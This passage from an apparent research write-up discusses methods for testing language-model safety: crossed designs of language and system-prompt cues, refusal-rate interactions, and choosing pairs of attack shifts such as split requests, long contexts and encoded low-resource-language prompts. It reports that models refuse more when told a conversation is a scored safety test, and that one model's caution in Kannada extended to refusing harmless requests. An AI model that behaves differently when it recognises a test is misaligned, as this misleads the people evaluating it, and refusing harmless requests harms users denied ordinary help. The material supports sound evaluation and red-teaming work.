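Garg and colleagues' study is an example of a crossed design. They sent four open-weight models requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, each preceded by one of five cues. The plainest cue told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the most explicit added that the conversation was a scored safety test. Every combination of language and cue used the same 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, so each model gave 11,970 answers. The regression groups all answers to the same request so that they are not treated as independent evidence.

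The explicit cue raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 points on average. This suggests that a safety test can overstate how often a model refuses in ordinary use if the model recognises the test. Comparing the increases gives the interaction between cue and language:

| Model | Increase in English | Average increase in Indic languages | Difference (points) |
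|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +16.1 | +9.4 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +10.6 | +20.0 | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.5 | +17.1 | +8.6 |
| Sarvam-M | +7.0 | +11.3 | +4.3 |

A positive difference means that the cue raised the refusal rate more in the Indic language than in English. The largest difference was 14.5 points, for Qwen3-32B in Kannada, where refusals rose by 25.1 points compared with 10.6 in English. The most negative was −13.6 points, for Gemma-3-27B in Telugu, where they rose by 2.5 points compared with 16.1 in English. The margins of error are about 7 and 6 points if the English and Indic changes are independent. Both differences are clearly not zero, although they are the extremes of 20 comparisons.

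Gemma had little room to improve in Telugu, because it already refused 91.5% of harmful requests with the plain cue. Its refusals could rise by at most 8.5 points, so the difference from English had to be at least 7.6 points below zero. In Kannada, the sign depends on the scale. The cue raised Gemma's refusals by only 5 points, but it multiplied the odds of refusal by about 3.7, compared with 2.9 in English. (The Kannada odds are imprecise because Gemma failed to refuse only four requests after the explicit cue.)

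At least some of Gemma's extra caution in Kannada was indiscriminate, which tests with only harmful requests could not have shown. In Kannada, the explicit cue raised refusals of harmless requests from 14.5% to 25.5%, more than twice the increase for harmful requests. In English, it raised refusals of harmless requests by half a percentage point.

The regressions in Garg and colleagues' paper contain only main effects, so none of them tests whether the cue works differently in different languages. Garg and colleagues conclude from the average increases that the cue's effect is at least as large in Indic languages as in English, but in Gemma it is smaller. Adding a language-by-cue term to each model's regression would test for this difference directly, and other researchers can do this with the 47,880 judged answers, all of which the team released.

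The judge counted an answer with no real help as a refusal, so some "refusals" may be misunderstandings. A native Telugu speaker agreed with the judge on only 79% of the Telugu labels, and in every disagreement the speaker thought the model had complied. The Tamil, Telugu and Kannada cues were drafts made with the help of machine translation, so the strength of the cue may vary by language.

### One-axis tests as a first screen

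With six on/off axes, a tester can run every pair. But ten languages and twelve framings produce 120 pairs from just two axes and only 22 single shifts, so it makes sense to test the single shifts first. These tests catch any shift that is dangerous alone, and with harmless requests they reveal shifts that the model can't understand. They also supply three of the four cells needed for any later contrast, if the later test uses the same model version and requests, and they show which pairs have no room left below 100% to be superadditive.

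Testers risk missing large interactions if they drop every shift that looks harmless on its own. Fu and colleagues reported results for 15 models. If a tester had combined split requests with long contexts only when each lowered a model's safety by at least 10 points alone, only Gemini-3-flash would have received the combined test. It had the most negative interaction, at −41 points. Requiring a 10-point drop from only one of the two shifts would have let through 13 models but still excluded GPT-oss-120b, which had the largest positive interaction (+54 points).

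Testers therefore can't choose pairs from single-shift results alone. They can also consider how likely users are to combine two shifts. An isiZulu speaker may well hold a long conversation in the language, but few ordinary users will encode a request in it. Severity matters too, because a small rise in help with weapons may be more important than a large rise in rude jokes. Sanchez (2016), in *A Review of Pair-wise Testing*, points out that standard covering arrays treat all pairs as equally important and may neglect risky ones.

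Two shifts that look weak separately are still worth testing together if they may cause failures in the same way, such as by making harm harder to recognise. They are also worth testing together if each may defeat a different safeguard, because when only one safeguard fails, the other may hide the failure.

Results from earlier models can also help. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had caused failures on the other three models. Within 25 tests, this order found 80% of the vulnerable questions on each Qwen model, while testing the strongest changes first found 65% on one and 68% on the other. Results about refusals may carry over less well, since the same two shifts can reinforce each other on one model and cancel out on another.

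Results from pairs can sometimes help predict the effects of larger combinations too. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) tested small image and text classifiers under each change alone and every pair of changes, then trained a model to predict accuracy under three or four changes. The predicted average accuracy for a group of tests was usually within a few points of the measured average. But in the group with the strongest combinations of three changes, the error reached 10.9 points on one task. An error that large could hide a serious rise in violations, so a tester should still run the combinations predicted to be worst.

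### Confirming a pair on new requests

Even if every true interaction were zero, the largest of the 15 contrasts in the 22-condition design would average well over 10 percentage points, given 100 unmatched answers per cell and rates near 50%. The tester therefore has to measure the chosen pairs again on requests that weren't used to choose them.

For the six axes, a first round could run all 22 conditions on 100 requests, for 2,200 answers. A second round could test three pairs on 400 new requests, along with their single shifts and the plain request. Three pairs involve at most six single shifts, so this round needs at most ten conditions and 4,000 answers. The margin of error for each pair's interaction is about 10 points, or 7 if the requests are matched across conditions and the results correlate as strongly as they did for Garg and colleagues' harmful requests. Harmless requests would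 add to these totals.

The tester should choose the measure and scale before the second round and report all three pairs, including any whose interaction disappears. When there are too many pairs to test them all in the first round, testing a random few of those the screen rejected would show how often the screen misses a dangerous combination.
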